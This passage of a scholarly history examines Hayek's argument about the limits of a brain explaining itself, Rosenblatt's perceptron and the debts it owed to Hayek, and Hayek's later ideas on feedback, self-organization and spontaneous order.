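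Hayek returned to this in his 1962 essay "Rules, Perception and Intelligibility", available in Spanish as *Reglas, percepción e inteligibilidad* (Hayek, 2018). He begins with skills. Small children follow rules of grammar that they cannot state. People recognise a timid or a proud walk without knowing which movements give it away, even though they have many words for ways of walking. Hayek cites a count of 59 such verbs and 67 such adjectives used in the Leipzig area alone.

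Hayek argued that we understand one another only because the same rules guide our minds. Whatever a person says relies on some of these rules, so nobody can state all of them. Conscious thought also depends on rules that cannot all be conscious. If they were, our awareness of each rule would need another rule to guide it, and so on without end. Hayek inferred that the highest level of mental activity is not conscious, and called it "supra-conscious".

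Hayek adds that no particular rule has to remain unstated forever. A mind may learn to state a rule that used to guide it unnoticed, but only by acquiring more complex rules that it cannot yet state, so some of its rules always remain unstated. He admits that he cannot rigorously prove that this limit exists.

### Does a description have to contain every state?

Hayek's counting argument of 1952 is flawed because it counts the properties of the object but the possible responses of the device. Suppose an object has ten properties, each present or absent, and the device has ten lamps, each on or off. The lamps can form 1,024 patterns, one for each kind of object. If we count properties and lamps, the object and the device both score ten, and if we count possible states, both score 1,024. The device seems more complex only because Hayek counted the two differently.

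Lamps do not solve the problem when devices must classify other devices, because telling apart all 2¹⁰²⁴ settings would take 1,024 lamps, far more than ten. Hayek is right that no device of this kind can have a separate response for every possible device of the same kind, but explaining one brain does not require a separate response for every possible brain.

Explaining the brain also doesn't require a list of everything it might do. A metre-long tape measure marked in millimetres can give a thousand different readings. Because they follow a rule, one sentence can describe them all: the tape shows an object's length to the nearest millimetre, up to a metre.

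Hayek makes a similar point earlier in the book. Suppose an animal has to learn that an event of type A, one of type B and one of type C together lead to a certain result. If there are ten events of each type, there are 1,000 combinations. An animal that already treats all the A's alike, and likewise the B's and the C's, needs to learn only one rule. Hayek uses this to show how a small brain can cope with a complicated world. He doesn't consider that people might use the same shortcut to explain a brain.

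Hayek could have made a better argument than the one he gave, based on how much a description of a brain can be shortened. That depends on how regular brains are. A hundred-page notebook cannot hold a complete copy of another full hundred-page notebook and a page of comments unless the text can be shortened. On Hayek's theory, the connections in a brain record a lifetime of particular events. If most of that record cannot be shortened, a brain working without aids could not hold a complete description of itself and still have room to think about it. But this is a limit on storage, and external storage such as written notes would remove it.

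Hayek also argues, without relying on counting, that a complete account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of that one, and so on forever. This would be a serious problem if a system could describe itself only by containing a small replica of itself. But programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own complete text without an infinite series of copies. The program stores a passage and uses it twice, once to print the instructions and once to print the stored passage itself.

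### Paper, machines and other people

Few people could multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, but most could do it on paper by applying a few simple rules repeatedly and writing down the results. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one fixed machine, given enough tape to write on, can imitate any other computing machine step by step, even one with far more elaborate rules. The imitator never has to represent all of the other machine's possible states at once, though it may take a very long time.

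Hayek partly conceded this point. He wrote that people who knew the principle on which the brain works might be able to build a machine that reproduced its action and predicted what it would do. He compared this to building a calculating machine, whose builders don't know the answers in advance, only that the answers will conform to the principles they built in. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind* attributes to Hayek the view that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind, which is a stronger claim than he made in 1952.

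Cooperation also seems to overcome the limit. By Hayek's measure, a thousand scientists are more complex than one brain, so nothing in his argument prevents them from explaining one together. Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, interprets him as placing intelligence in a coalition of people with their tools and their society. If that is right, the question should be about the coalition rather than the lone brain. A defender could answer that the tools and the society would then need explaining too, and that the coalition cannot fully explain itself. That may be true, but it would not prevent the coalition from explaining any single member.

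A better defence relies on Hayek's definition of explanation. If explaining means forming a model in a brain, then a room full of computer output explains nothing until somebody understands it. The prediction machine could predict what we will do, but we would still not know why. This defence protects Hayek's conclusion but makes it much less interesting. Nobody has a complete model of an airliner in their head either. Thousands of engineers each understand a part, and the drawings record the rest. If a full explanation has to fit inside one head, then we have only explanations of the principle for most large machines too, and minds are not special in this respect.

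### Cantor and Gödel

In the 1962 essay, Hayek drew support from Georg Cantor's proof that any collection has more sub-collections than members. A collection of ten objects, for example, has 1,024 sub-collections, counting the empty one and the one containing all ten. Hayek took this to mean that any system of classification has more classes than things to classify, and that presumably no system of classes can contain itself. He added that he did not feel competent to attempt a proof.

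Cantor's theorem is about all possible groups, but a working classifier uses only a few of them. For example, a hospital can sort a thousand patients into twenty wards. A collection can also be described whatever its size. The phrase "all the even numbers" describes an infinite collection in four words.

Hayek also thought his conclusion was closely related to a famous result of the logician Kurt Gödel, which he suggested was a special case of his own more general principle. Krajewski, in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, states the result for formal theories, which are systems that derive sentences from axioms by fixed rules. If such a theory is consistent and can express a certain amount of arithmetic, there is a true sentence that it cannot prove. According to Gödel's second theorem, the sentence expressing the theory's own consistency is one of these.

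To prove his claim about minds from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Hayek would have had to show that a brain is a consistent formal theory, and that failing to explain oneself is the same as failing to prove a sentence. He showed neither. The network in *The Sensory Order* sorts impulses, and he gives it no axioms. Gödel's method also raises a difficulty for Hayek, because it works by describing a theory's own formulas and proofs in the language of arithmetic. Such a theory can describe its own rules in full, even though it cannot prove every true sentence of arithmetic.

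The comparison with Gödel's theorem is an analogy. Both cases involve something that a system cannot settle from the inside, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a brain cannot describe a brain. Lewis points out that Hayek did not mention Gödel until 1962, almost twenty years after he first published the argument, and suggests that Hayek noticed the similarity afterwards. In the book, Hayek had presented the counting argument as an attempt at a strict proof, but by 1962 he was more cautious. At the end of the essay, he writes that a proof would require constructing a formal model of two systems that recognise rules and communicate with each other, then showing that both must follow some common rules that they cannot communicate. He said that this was beyond him.

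### Explanation, prediction and control

Hayek often mentions explanation and prediction together, as if a limit on one were a limit on the other. Explanation, prediction and control are better considered separately.

Hayek's argument is strongest against the possibility of a complete explanation, and even then it applies only to a single brain working without aids. It does little to establish how much detail such a brain could explain. Hayek held that explanations in principle and explanations in detail differ in degree, so an incomplete explanation could still cover nearly everything anyone wanted to know.

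Exact prediction is a different matter, because people can predict things they cannot explain. Someone may know from long acquaintance that a friend will order tea, without any idea of what is happening in the friend's nerves. Hayek accepted that our own experience of thinking lets us predict other people to some extent, and he thought a machine might predict them better. People who try to predict themselves face a special difficulty. A woman who works out that she is about to order tea may order coffee just to be contrary, though a silent observer could still predict her correctly.

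These sections of the book contain no argument about control, which often requires neither explanation nor exact prediction. For example, Lewis describes how Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the science of control systems), analysed picking up a pencil. A higher centre in the brain sets the goal of reducing the distance between hand and pencil to zero. Lower centres work out the movements of the shoulder, elbow and fingers through feedback. The higher centre therefore controls where the hand ends up without specifying what each muscle does.

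The higher centre does not decide each particular movement, so in that sense it lacks detailed control. But Hayek's limit on explanation does not rule out such control by itself. We would also have to assume that nobody can decide the particular states of something they cannot fully explain. That assumption is false in general, since a librarian can decide where every book goes without having read any of them. It is more plausible when control means choosing the parts to get a particular result, because that requires knowing what the parts will do together. Even then, Hayek's argument is about a brain trying to explain something as complex as itself with no outside help, and surgeons with scanners and people who build AI are not in that position.

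## What Rosenblatt took from Hayek, 1958 to 1962

Hayek thought people who knew the principle on which the brain works might be able to build a machine that reproduced its action. By 1957, five years after *The Sensory Order* came out, Frank Rosenblatt was designing one. Rosenblatt, a research psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, had earlier done research on schizophrenia and built a computer to analyse the data for his doctoral thesis. He had become convinced that psychologists needed to understand the physical processes behind memory and thought before they could have sound theories. The US Office of Naval Research began funding his project in July 1957.

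Rosenblatt cited Hayek in at least three publications. He introduced the perceptron to general readers in the summer 1958 issue of *Research Trends*, his laboratory's magazine. That November, he presented its mathematical theory in *The Perceptron*, published in *Psychological Review*. *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) extended the theory to a book of more than 600 pages.

### The passages on Hayek

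Rosenblatt never mentions Hayek in the text of the magazine article, but *The Sensory Order* is one of its only three references, along with Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior* and one of Rosenblatt's own technical reports. He started from an assumption very close to Hayek's, that we have to learn how the world of light, sound, temperature and pressure is organised. On this view, a creature with perfect eyesight that had never learned to tell shapes apart would find two squares no more alike than a square and a circle. He admitted that nobody had shown whether this is true of people, who cannot report what they experienced as infants.

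In the *Psychological Review* paper, Rosenblatt divided earlier theorists into two groups. Some, including McCulloch and Pitts, had used symbolic logic to design networks that perform a given task. Their mathematics was exact, but he thought their networks were too unlike real brains for refinement to help. Hebb, Eccles, the psychologist Peter Milner and Hayek had paid more attention to real nervous systems, but he found them "less exact in their formulations and far from rigorous in their analysis", and it was hard to tell whether the systems they described would work. He therefore proposed to treat their writings as suggestions about what to investigate, and added that Hebb's and Hayek's work was the "most suggestive" for his own theory.

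Rosenblatt praised and criticized Hayek in the same paragraph. He thought Hayek had suggested a promising direction but had not shown that it would produce results.

Rosenblatt then listed five assumptions. He attributed the position they summarise to Hebb, Hayek, Uttley and Ashby "in particular", and wrote that the theory of the perceptron is based on it. This is the paper's strongest statement of his debt to Hayek, but he credited the four jointly and did not indicate which of them supplied which assumption.

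In the introduction to his 1962 book, Rosenblatt distinguished his influences more carefully. His model of the single neuron came directly from McCulloch and Pitts. He shared his preference for probability theory with Ashby, Uttley, John von Neumann and others. Hebb, Hayek and the experimental findings of the psychologist Karl Lashley had "heavily influenced" his basic philosophical approach.

The book's historical chapter adds one sentence about the content of Hayek's theory. Rosenblatt writes that Hayek treats recognising the attributes of a stimulus as essentially a problem of classification, and that this view inspired Uttley to design a classifying machine that would put the approach into more rigorous mathematical form.

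This evidence is second-hand, and Uttley's own account of where he got the idea would be better. The title of the Uttley paper that Rosenblatt cited in 1958, "Conditional Probability Machines and Conditioned Reflexes", suggests why Hayek's theory might have appealed to Uttley. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given another. If a bell rings 20 times and food follows 18 times, the probability of food given the bell is 18/20, or 0.9. Such numbers could measure the relative frequencies that Hayek wanted connections to record. If Rosenblatt was right about Uttley, Hayek also influenced the perceptron indirectly, through another of the four people whose position the perceptron rests on.

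### The five assumptions compared with Hayek's book

Only two of the five assumptions match *The Sensory Order* closely. One of those two was common property at the time.

Rosenblatt's first assumption was that the connections involved in learning differ from one organism to another, and that at birth the most important networks are largely random, with minimal genetic constraints. Hayek also thought that connections differ between organisms, but his theory does not include random wiring. It starts from a brain with no connections, though it allows for inherited ones. Hebb is a likelier source for the idea of random wiring. The psychologist N. S. Sutherland, whom Rosenblatt quoted in 1962, took Hebb to mean that the circuits for recognising a given shape vary between individuals partly by chance.

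The second assumption is that the network is plastic. After a period of activity, a stimulus to one set of cells becomes more or less likely to set off another set, because the neurons have undergone some lasting change. This is close to Hayek's view that impulses that occur together create connections, although Hayek did not put it in terms of probability. But Hayek called the formation of such connections "an almost universally accepted hypothesis", so Rosenblatt could have found it in most of the psychology he read.

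Third, exposure to many stimuli leads similar ones to form pathways to the same responding cells, and very dissimilar ones to form pathways to different cells. Hayek expected this too, but because in his theory stimuli become similar by occurring with the same other stimuli. Rosenblatt wrote that the meaning of "similar" must depend on the particular physical system, and its meaning in the perceptron differed from Hayek's.

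Rosenblatt's fourth assumption is that positive or negative reinforcement can help or hinder the connections that are forming. Hayek has little that corresponds to this. He discusses hunger, thirst and other needs, and says that stimuli acquire a special "pragmatic" significance because they can satisfy these needs. A hungry animal, for example, will search for the sight and smell of food. But his chapter on behaviour contains no rule by which success strengthens a connection or failure weakens one.

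The fifth sounds most like Hayek. Rosenblatt held that similarity depends on the physical organisation of the perceiving system and need not be a property of geometrical or other formal classes of stimuli. That organisation develops through contact with a particular environment, so the system and its surroundings together largely determine the kinds of "things" into which the system divides the world. Hayek had made both points, the first with his ball-sorting machine and the second in his account of the map.

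### Sensory points, association units and responses

A perceptron consists of units and the connections among them. Rosenblatt described one that takes pictures as input. Its "retina" is a field of sensory points, each of which is on when light falls on it and off otherwise. Association units behind the retina are threshold units, each with excitatory and inhibitory connections from a number of sensory points scattered at random over the retina. The association units send signals to response units, which indicate what the perceptron has recognised. For example, one response might indicate a square and another a circle.

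The designer sets each association unit's threshold and number of connections, but not which points it connects to. In the magazine article, Rosenblatt explained that a table of random numbers could determine these connections.

Learning changes what Rosenblatt called the value of an association unit, which is the strength of the signal it sends when it fires. In the simplest version, a unit's value rises by one each time it is active and never falls. In another, active units gain value while inactive ones feeding the same response lose it, so that the total stays constant. The response unit that receives the strongest signal suppresses the others. The association units that feed that response unit then gain value, which makes the same response more likely the next time the picture appears.

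Training changes how much the association units count but not how they are wired to the retina, so a given square activates the same units before and after training. The more association units two squares both activate, the more alike they are to the perceptron, and this overlap usually arises because the squares cover some of the same sensory points. The squares never need to appear together or with the same third thing. This differs from Hayek's theory, in which experience creates the likeness.

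Hayek and Rosenblatt agree about memory. Rosenblatt contrasted two views of how the brain remembers. In the first, it stores a coded image of each stimulus, and someone who knew the code could reconstruct the original from it. In the second, it stores no images and instead forms new connections that favour some responses over others. Rosenblatt adopted the second view, which he called the empiricist or "connectionist" position. One advantage is that recognition needs no search through stored images, because a new stimulus follows pathways left by earlier ones. Memory is also spread across the association units, so removing some of them weakens every association only slightly.

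### Random dots, squares and circles

Rosenblatt's main results concern what a perceptron can do with stimuli it has not seen before. He worked them out mathematically for two kinds of environment.

In what Rosenblatt called an ideal environment, the stimuli are random patterns of dots. Suppose the experimenter shows the perceptron 1,000 of them, forcing one response to the first 500 and another to the rest. The perceptron can learn to respond correctly to these patterns more often than chance, though it does worse as the number of patterns grows. But Rosenblatt proved that its probability of generalising correctly to a new random pattern never rises above 0.5, which is chance. The experimenter divided the patterns arbitrarily, so nothing about a new one makes it belong to either group.

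The result is different if each response goes with a distinct class of stimuli, such as squares and circles of various sizes in various positions. Whether the perceptron can then generalise depends on three quantities:

- *P*ₐ is the proportion of association units that an average stimulus activates.
- *P*c₁₁ is the probability that a unit activated by one member of class 1 will also respond to another member of class 1.
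- *P*c₁₂ is the probability that a unit activated by a member of class 1 will also respond to a member of class 2.

The perceptron will eventually do better than chance on class 1 if *P*c₁₁ > *P*ₐ > *P*c₁₂, that is, if two squares share more active units than chance would produce and a square and a circle share fewer.

To see why this works, suppose (with made-up numbers) that 1,000 association units feed the response "square" and another 1,000 feed the response "circle". Each picture activates 100 units in each group, so *P*ₐ is 0.1. Two squares share 30 active units in each group (*P*c₁₁ = 0.3), and a square and a circle share 5 (*P*c₁₂ = 0.05). The experimenter shows the perceptron one square and forces the response "square", so the 100 active units in the "square" group gain value. Then the experimenter does the same with a circle and the response "circle". A square the perceptron has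 never been shown will activate about 30 units that gained value from the first square and only 5 that gained value from the circle, so the response "square" gets the stronger signal.

With enough training, the perceptron does equally well on familiar and new pictures. In the magazine article, Rosenblatt gave figures for a small perceptron with 100 association units feeding each response. After training on 100 squares and 100 circles, its probability of responding correctly should be 0.92 for a familiar picture and 0.85 for a new one. With unlimited training, the first figure falls and the second rises until both reach 0.887. More association units bring this limit closer to 1. These were predictions from the equations, but he reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed the main ones.

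Hayek had argued that a network can acquire a useful order because stimuli occur in regular combinations. Rosenblatt could now prove something similar for a specific machine and state how much regularity was enough. There was something general to learn from squares and circles, but not from random dots.

Rosenblatt also found that a perceptron had great difficulty with instructions that depend on a relation between two things, such as "Name the object left of the square". It could learn to name the colour of a stimulus on the left and the shape of one on the right, but he thought that handling relations would require a system more advanced in principle. Hayek had not shown how a network would learn to recognise relations, such as the intervals in a tune, and the first perceptron did not solve that problem.

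### Forming classes without a teacher

In these experiments a person specifies which response the perceptron should give. Hayek's network has no such teacher, and Rosenblatt also wanted to know what a perceptron would do without one.

Rosenblatt first found that a perceptron which keeps all its gains in value eventually gives the same response to every stimulus. Hayek's network has a similar problem if nothing ever weakens its connections.

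Rosenblatt's remedy was to let the values decay at a rate proportional to their size. Each value then stops growing and settles at a level that depends on how active its unit is. With this change, the perceptron could form classes on its own. Rosenblatt described showing it a random series of stimuli from two dissimilar classes and automatically reinforcing every response, whether or not it was "right". The perceptron tended towards a stable state in which it responded with 1 to members of one class and 0 to members of the other. He called this "spontaneous" concept formation.

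Simulations of this kind of perceptron were still under way in the summer of 1958, but by November Rosenblatt had reported in print that they had succeeded. He also had a proof, though he described its scope in two ways. In the magazine, he claimed that such a perceptron would divide the stimuli of any environment into meaningful classes. He made a much narrower claim in the journal, about two dissimilar classes, and this was the claim he said the simulations had confirmed.

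This result is the closest in the early papers to Hayek's picture of a mind that sorts stimuli without instruction. The experimenter still chose the stimuli, the number of units and the rate of decay, but did not decide which response would go with which class.

### Learning from mistakes

In 1958 Rosenblatt considered perceptrons in which an active unit could lose value as well as gain it, so that an experimenter could reward correct responses and punish wrong ones. In his 1962 book, he also analysed error-correction training, in which values change only after a mistake. Every active association unit gains value if the response was too low and loses value if it was too high.

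A perceptron with three association units and one response unit is enough to show the procedure. Stimulus A activates units 1 and 2, and stimulus B activates units 2 and 3. The experimenter wants A to produce a positive sum and B a negative one. All three units start with a value of 0, and each correction changes the value of each active unit by 1.

| Step | Stimulus | Sum of active values | Sum wanted | Values afterwards |
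|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 + 0 = 0 | positive | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | B | 1 + 0 = 1 | negative | (1, 0, −1) |
| 3 | A | 1 + 0 = 1 | positive | no change |
| 4 | B | 0 − 1 = −1 | negative | no change |

Two corrections are enough. Unit 2 responds to both stimuli, so it cannot help tell them apart, and its final value is 0.

If the experimenter instead wants a negative sum for A and a positive one for B, the first correction gives (−1, −1, 0) and the second gives (−1, 0, 1). The wiring, the stimuli and their order are the same as before, but the values of units 1 and 3 have changed sign. In both cases, the experimenter chose the goal but set no value by hand.

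Hayek's network could not learn these two lessons, because its connections depend only on which stimuli occur together, and the same stimuli occur together in both cases.

Rosenblatt and his colleagues also proved that if some set of values gives the right response to every stimulus, and every stimulus keeps coming up, error correction will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. If no such set exists, the procedure can go on correcting forever. This would happen, for instance, if two stimuli that needed different responses activated exactly the same association units. The book also has a section on "back-propagating" error correction, for perceptrons in which the connections from the sensory points can change too.

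### Monotypic and genotypic models

Rosenblatt thought of the perceptron primarily as a model of the brain. In the preface to the 1962 book, he complained about popularisers who wrote the word with a capital P, as if it named a particular machine. When people asked him how Perceptron was performing today, he was tempted to reply, "Very well, thank you, and how are Neutron and Electron behaving?" He was interested in a whole class of networks.

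In Rosenblatt's terms, a theorist building a *monotypic* model starts with a task, such as converting a picture to a standard size and position and then comparing it with stored measurements. The theorist designs a network of neuron-like switches to do this, specifying every connection, and then looks for resemblances to the brain. A *genotypic* model starts with rules for generating networks. The rules may fix the properties of the units and the chance that one unit connects to another, but leave the exact wiring open. The theorist then works out what networks built by these rules have in common.

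Rosenblatt thought that genes must build brains in something like the genotypic way, through prohibitions, biases and preferences rather than a detailed blueprint. He objected that monotypic models require a complete description of a species' behaviour, which nobody has for any species. The designs often need more neurons than the animal has, and a single misplaced connection can stop some of them from working. He also thought that designing one more circuit for a task proves very little, because so many different circuits can perform it.

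Sutherland had objected that if Hebb was right that each brain uses different circuits to recognise the same shape, nobody could predict behaviour in detail from a model of the circuits. Rosenblatt replied with a comparison to statistical mechanics, in which physicists derive the regular behaviour of a gas, such as its pressure, from the disorderly motion of its molecules without following each one. He believed he could predict the perceptron's learning curves from six measurable quantities: the numbers of excitatory and inhibitory connections to each association unit, its threshold, the proportion of responses it feeds, and the numbers of association and response units.

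Rosenblatt's approach has much in common with Hayek's "explanation of the principle", since both explain a kind of system and leave its particular connections aside, though for different reasons. Hayek thought a human mind could never master the particulars of a human brain. Rosenblatt could in principle have listed every connection in a perceptron, which he described as a system whose "anatomy" is completely known, but he left the wiring to chance because he wanted laws that would hold however it turned out. His laws also gave exact probabilities, which Hayek's theory did not.

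Rosenblatt places Hayek's theory in the history of the genotypic approach, but in the chapter that introduces the distinction, he does not connect it with this part of Hayek's thought. He credits the first systematic attempt at a genotypic model to Alfonso Shimbel and Anatol Rapoport, who in 1948 calculated how activity would spread through networks with randomly distributed connections and thresholds.

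### How much of the perceptron came from Hayek?

The citations show that Rosenblatt knew *The Sensory Order*, took it seriously and considered it an influence on his general approach. He was probably sincere, since an unknown psychologist of thirty had little to gain from telling other psychologists that he had learned from an economist. And when he had room for only three references, he gave one to Hayek.

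Rosenblatt's acknowledgments of Hayek do not show that any part of the perceptron's mechanism came from him. When Rosenblatt acknowledged more specific debts, he usually named other people. The threshold unit came from McCulloch and Pitts. In 1958 his examples of the connectionist view of memory were theories by Hebb and the psychologist Clark Hull. Later in the same paper he called Hebb's work a source of inspiration for much of what he was proposing, but he said nothing similar about Hayek. In 1962 he described Hayek's theory in one sentence and discussed Hebb's at some length, including an inconclusive attempt by Nathaniel Rochester and his colleagues to test it on an IBM computer.

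Rosenblatt could have taken most of the five assumptions from Hebb alone. Hebb's theory includes connections that change with activity, circuits that differ between individuals, and the idea that people have to learn to perceive shapes. Reinforcement was a standard topic in the psychology of learning. The fifth assumption, that likeness depends on the perceiving system, is the best candidate for Hayek's influence, because Hayek states it more generally than Hebb and puts it at the centre of his theory. Hebb's belief that perception is learned suggests a similar idea, though, so Rosenblatt could have reached the assumption without Hayek, even if Hayek is a plausible source.

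Rosenblatt contributed much more than he could have taken from either of them. He replaced a verbal description with units, thresholds and values, used probability theory to analyse networks whose exact wiring he did not know, and stated a condition under which they generalise. He also introduced decay to make unsupervised sorting work, and later added error correction and proved that it succeeds. Some of this had a precedent much closer to the perceptron than Hayek's work. In 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated a randomly connected network that learned, and Rosenblatt acknowledged that it generalised by essentially the same mechanism as a simple perceptron.

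*The Sensory Order* is more likely to have influenced what Rosenblatt thought the perceptron was for than how he designed it. Without the book, the perceptron would probably have had the same units, random wiring and learning rules. By his own account in 1962, Rosenblatt began with a narrower problem, explaining Lashley's evidence that memories are spread widely through the brain. He soon decided that he could not explain how a brain remembers without asking what it remembers, and the perceptron became a model of perception as well. He does not credit this change to Hayek, but it brought him to the question Hayek's book is about, how a network of nerves comes to treat different stimuli as the same.

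## Mind, market and self-organization in Hayek's later work, 1952 to 1982

Hayek described the relation between *The Sensory Order* and his other work very differently in 1952 and 1979. In the book's preface, he wrote that his excursion into psychology had "little connexion" with whatever competence he possessed in another field. He added only that the basic idea had often helped him with the methods of the social sciences, and that a concern with the logic of social theory had brought him back to it. But in a footnote to the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he wrote that his conceptions of evolution and of a spontaneous order had formed largely while he was working on *The Sensory Order*.

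The two statements are compatible if the "other field" was technical economics, since spontaneous order belongs to a wider theory of society. But the second is probably overstated. Hayek had published his argument about prices and dispersed knowledge by 1945, the year he began work on the book according to *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva, 2015). In the same footnote, Hayek also wrote that what he had learned in the social sciences helped him work out his psychology.

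When Hayek called the mind an order in 1952, he was not yet using the term "spontaneous order", which later grouped organisms, languages and markets together. Lewis (2015), in *Systems, Structural Properties, and Levels of Organisation*, traces Hayek's first use of the term to lectures he gave in Cairo in 1955. Hancock (2024), in *Spontaneity and Control*, dates it to 1960 and credits the phrase to Hayek's friend Michael Polanyi, who published "Planning and Spontaneous Order" in 1948. The Cairo lectures settle the disagreement in Lewis's favour, unless someone finds an earlier use.

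### What Hayek borrowed from cybernetics and biology

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics. Its main concept is negative feedback, in which a system responds to a deviation from some state by reducing the deviation. For example, the body sweats when it is too hot and shivers when it is too cold.

Hayek used feedback to explain bodily movement and to argue that living things are not alone in having purposes. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device that would use an enemy aircraft's past path to predict its position, so that a gun could aim ahead of it. Hayek counted such predictors, along with automatic pilots, as purposive machines. He thought a system acts purposively if it forms some model of the possible results of its actions and then selects among them. In this respect, he thought, a brain differs from an automatic pilot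 only in degree.

Hayek held this view before cybernetics influenced him. Oliva found it in a 1945 draft of the book, which contains no sign of cybernetic influence. Cybernetics later gave him evidence for it from engineering.

Popper was not convinced, and told Hayek in 1952 that no causal theory of the mind could be true because none could explain human language. People use language to express their own state, to trigger a response in others, to describe things and to argue, and Popper thought a physical theory could cover only the first two uses. Hayek tried to answer him in the unfinished "Within Systems and About Systems" by imagining two classifying machines that communicate. He could explain how one machine's signal that fuel was low might cause the other to fetch more, but the manuscript breaks off while he is trying to explain description.

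Hayek later applied feedback to markets, where it suited his purposes better. In 1976 he described the market as adjusting through responses to the gap between expected and actual results. Suppose a baker expects to sell 200 loaves but sells 150. The baker will bake fewer or lower the price, and will also buy less flour, which changes the miller's plans. Hayek had described an animal reaching for an object in almost exactly the same way in 1952, except that the baker also learns what to expect the next day.

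Wiener thought the free market had no self-correcting tendency, and pointed to booms, slumps and wars. Hayek found more support in the biologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1959 compared Adam Smith's theory of prices to Darwin's theory of evolution. Merchants who charge too much lose customers and those who charge too little lose money, which keeps prices near their natural level without anyone planning it, much as the deaths of badly adapted animals keep a species near the form that suits its surroundings.

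Ludwig von Bertalanffy, a biologist and a friend of Hayek's from Vienna, thought feedback could explain how an existing structure stays in balance, but not how it arose or how it changes. He proposed a general theory of systems, meaning sets of parts whose behaviour depends on how they are related. He was especially interested in open systems such as living things, which can build up order because they take in matter and energy from outside. Hayek seems to have accepted this limit on feedback. Oliva points out that Hayek described the price mechanism in terms of feedback but never described the evolution of a society's rules that way.

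Oliva and Lewis differ mainly in emphasis. Oliva puts negative feedback at the centre of Hayek's account of purpose, and holds that the book makes no direct use of Bertalanffy's rival approach to purpose. Lewis is more interested in how mind depends on nerves, and he finds Bertalanffy's influence in whole passages on that subject. Lewis's evidence is good. The passages are missing from the 1945 draft, they resemble Bertalanffy's writing, and letters show that Hayek was reading Bertalanffy in 1947 and sent him the manuscript in 1950.

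Lewis also argues that Bertalanffy shaped an important 1967 essay in which Hayek treated the coordination of people's plans as a property of the whole market that no individual has. This is harder to establish, because Hayek doesn't name Bertalanffy there. Both scholars credit cybernetics and systems theory with giving Hayek a vocabulary and some scientific respectability, but not his central ideas.

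### The Illinois symposium of June 1960

Cybernetics also brought Hayek into the same circle as Rosenblatt. Heinz von Foerster, who directed the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, invited Hayek to a symposium on self-organization, in which a system forms order without an outside organizer.

Scholars disagree about the year of the meeting. Oliva gives 1961, as does a library catalogue entry for the proceedings, Von Foerster and Zopf's *Principles of self-organization* (1962). Lewis gives June 1960, which fits two letters that Hancock quotes. In January 1960 Hayek thanked von Foerster for the invitation, and in April Bertalanffy proposed a topic. The 1961 date may come from the proceedings, since a small printing for the participants appeared that year.

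Hayek had offered to speak on "The Causal Determination of Purposive Action" and on "Higher Level Regularities". He attended but withdrew his talk because he felt ill. He later told von Foerster that he had given up smoking a few days earlier, and that his puzzling symptoms vanished a year later when he started again.

Rosenblatt contributed a paper to the proceedings, "Strategic Approaches to the Study of Brain Models", so he was almost certainly there too. He had described the perceptron in print two years before the symposium, so the symposium was not a source for it. The proceedings show no sign that he and Hayek exchanged ideas. Lewis found only a few mentions of Hayek in the volume, none with any intellectual content.

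In 1960 Murray Babcock, a doctoral student at von Foerster's laboratory, designed the Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton, a machine less famous than Rosenblatt's that used artificial neurons to imitate the way living things adapt. Babcock wrote in a technical report that it was meant to work very much like the brain in Hayek's theory. Rosenblatt had acknowledged Hayek's general approach but had never compared it so directly with how his own machine worked. Babcock's remark does not show whether he took the design from Hayek or noticed the similarity afterwards.

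Stafford Beer's talk seems to have impressed Hayek most. Beer, a British management scientist, wanted to build a fully automatic factory with a self-organizing "brain". He hoped to use a colony of animals as the brain, turning information about the business into changes in their surroundings and letting their response guide the factory. He later tried this with water fleas, which he fed iron filings so that they would react to a magnetic field. The experiment failed because the fleas excreted the iron, which filled the water with tiny magnets.

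Beer wrote in his diary that Hayek thought the approach a "revelation", though Beer's is the only account of this. They were unlikely allies, since Beer was a socialist who later helped Salvador Allende's government in Chile manage its economy. Hancock argues that they nevertheless shared a theory of knowledge and control. Neither believed that anyone could fully understand an economy, and both wanted to use its self-organizing forces. Beer's factory is a useful case because it combines self-organization with a purpose that somebody chose. The water fleas would have arranged themselves without instructions, but their colony would have served the factory's owners.

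### Patterns that we can predict without the details

At the University of Virginia in 1961, Hayek again discussed higher-level regularities, meaning features of a whole pattern that we can know without knowing its particular parts. One of his examples is economists' equations for market equilibrium. They describe how prices, costs and quantities will be related, but nobody has the data to calculate each price from them.

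Hayek developed the idea in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964). In *The Sensory Order*, he had measured a thing's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to. He now proposed instead to count the smallest number of elements a pattern needs to show all the features typical of its kind. Two bodies are enough to show how gravity works, but a few cells could not do everything a living animal does. By this measure, he considered life, mind and society more complex than most of what physicists study.

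Hayek wrote in this essay that new patterns can emerge as the number of connected elements grows. Lewis writes in *The Emergence of “Emergence” in the Work of F.A. Hayek* that Hayek used the word "emergence" nowhere else, although the idea is already present in his student paper of 1920.

Predicting a pattern is less informative than predicting an event, but Hayek insisted that such predictions can still be tested. Darwin's theory does not tell us which species will appear next, but it does rule some things out. Hayek wrote that the theory would be cast into doubt if horses began to give birth to foals with wings. This argument extends his earlier distinction between explaining a principle and explaining a detail.

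The essay groups minds and societies together because of how much we can know about them. This does not mean that both are spontaneous orders, since a complicated thing might have a designer.

### Made orders and grown orders

Hayek dealt with design in the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973). Elements form an order, in his sense, if knowing some of them allows us to form expectations about the rest that have a good chance of being correct. He used the Greek word *taxis* for an order that someone makes and *cosmos* for one that grows. His discussion yields four tests:

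| Test | Made order (*taxis*) | Grown order (*cosmos*) |
|---|---|---|
| Who places the elements? | Someone arranges them or assigns their positions | Nobody; each responds to its own circumstances |
| Does the whole have a purpose? | Yes, its maker's | No particular one, though its members may use it for their own |
| Whose knowledge does it use? | Mainly that of the people in charge | Knowledge spread among all its members |
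| What kind of rules does it rest on? | Commands, and rules for carrying out assigned tasks | General rules that do not depend on any shared purpose |

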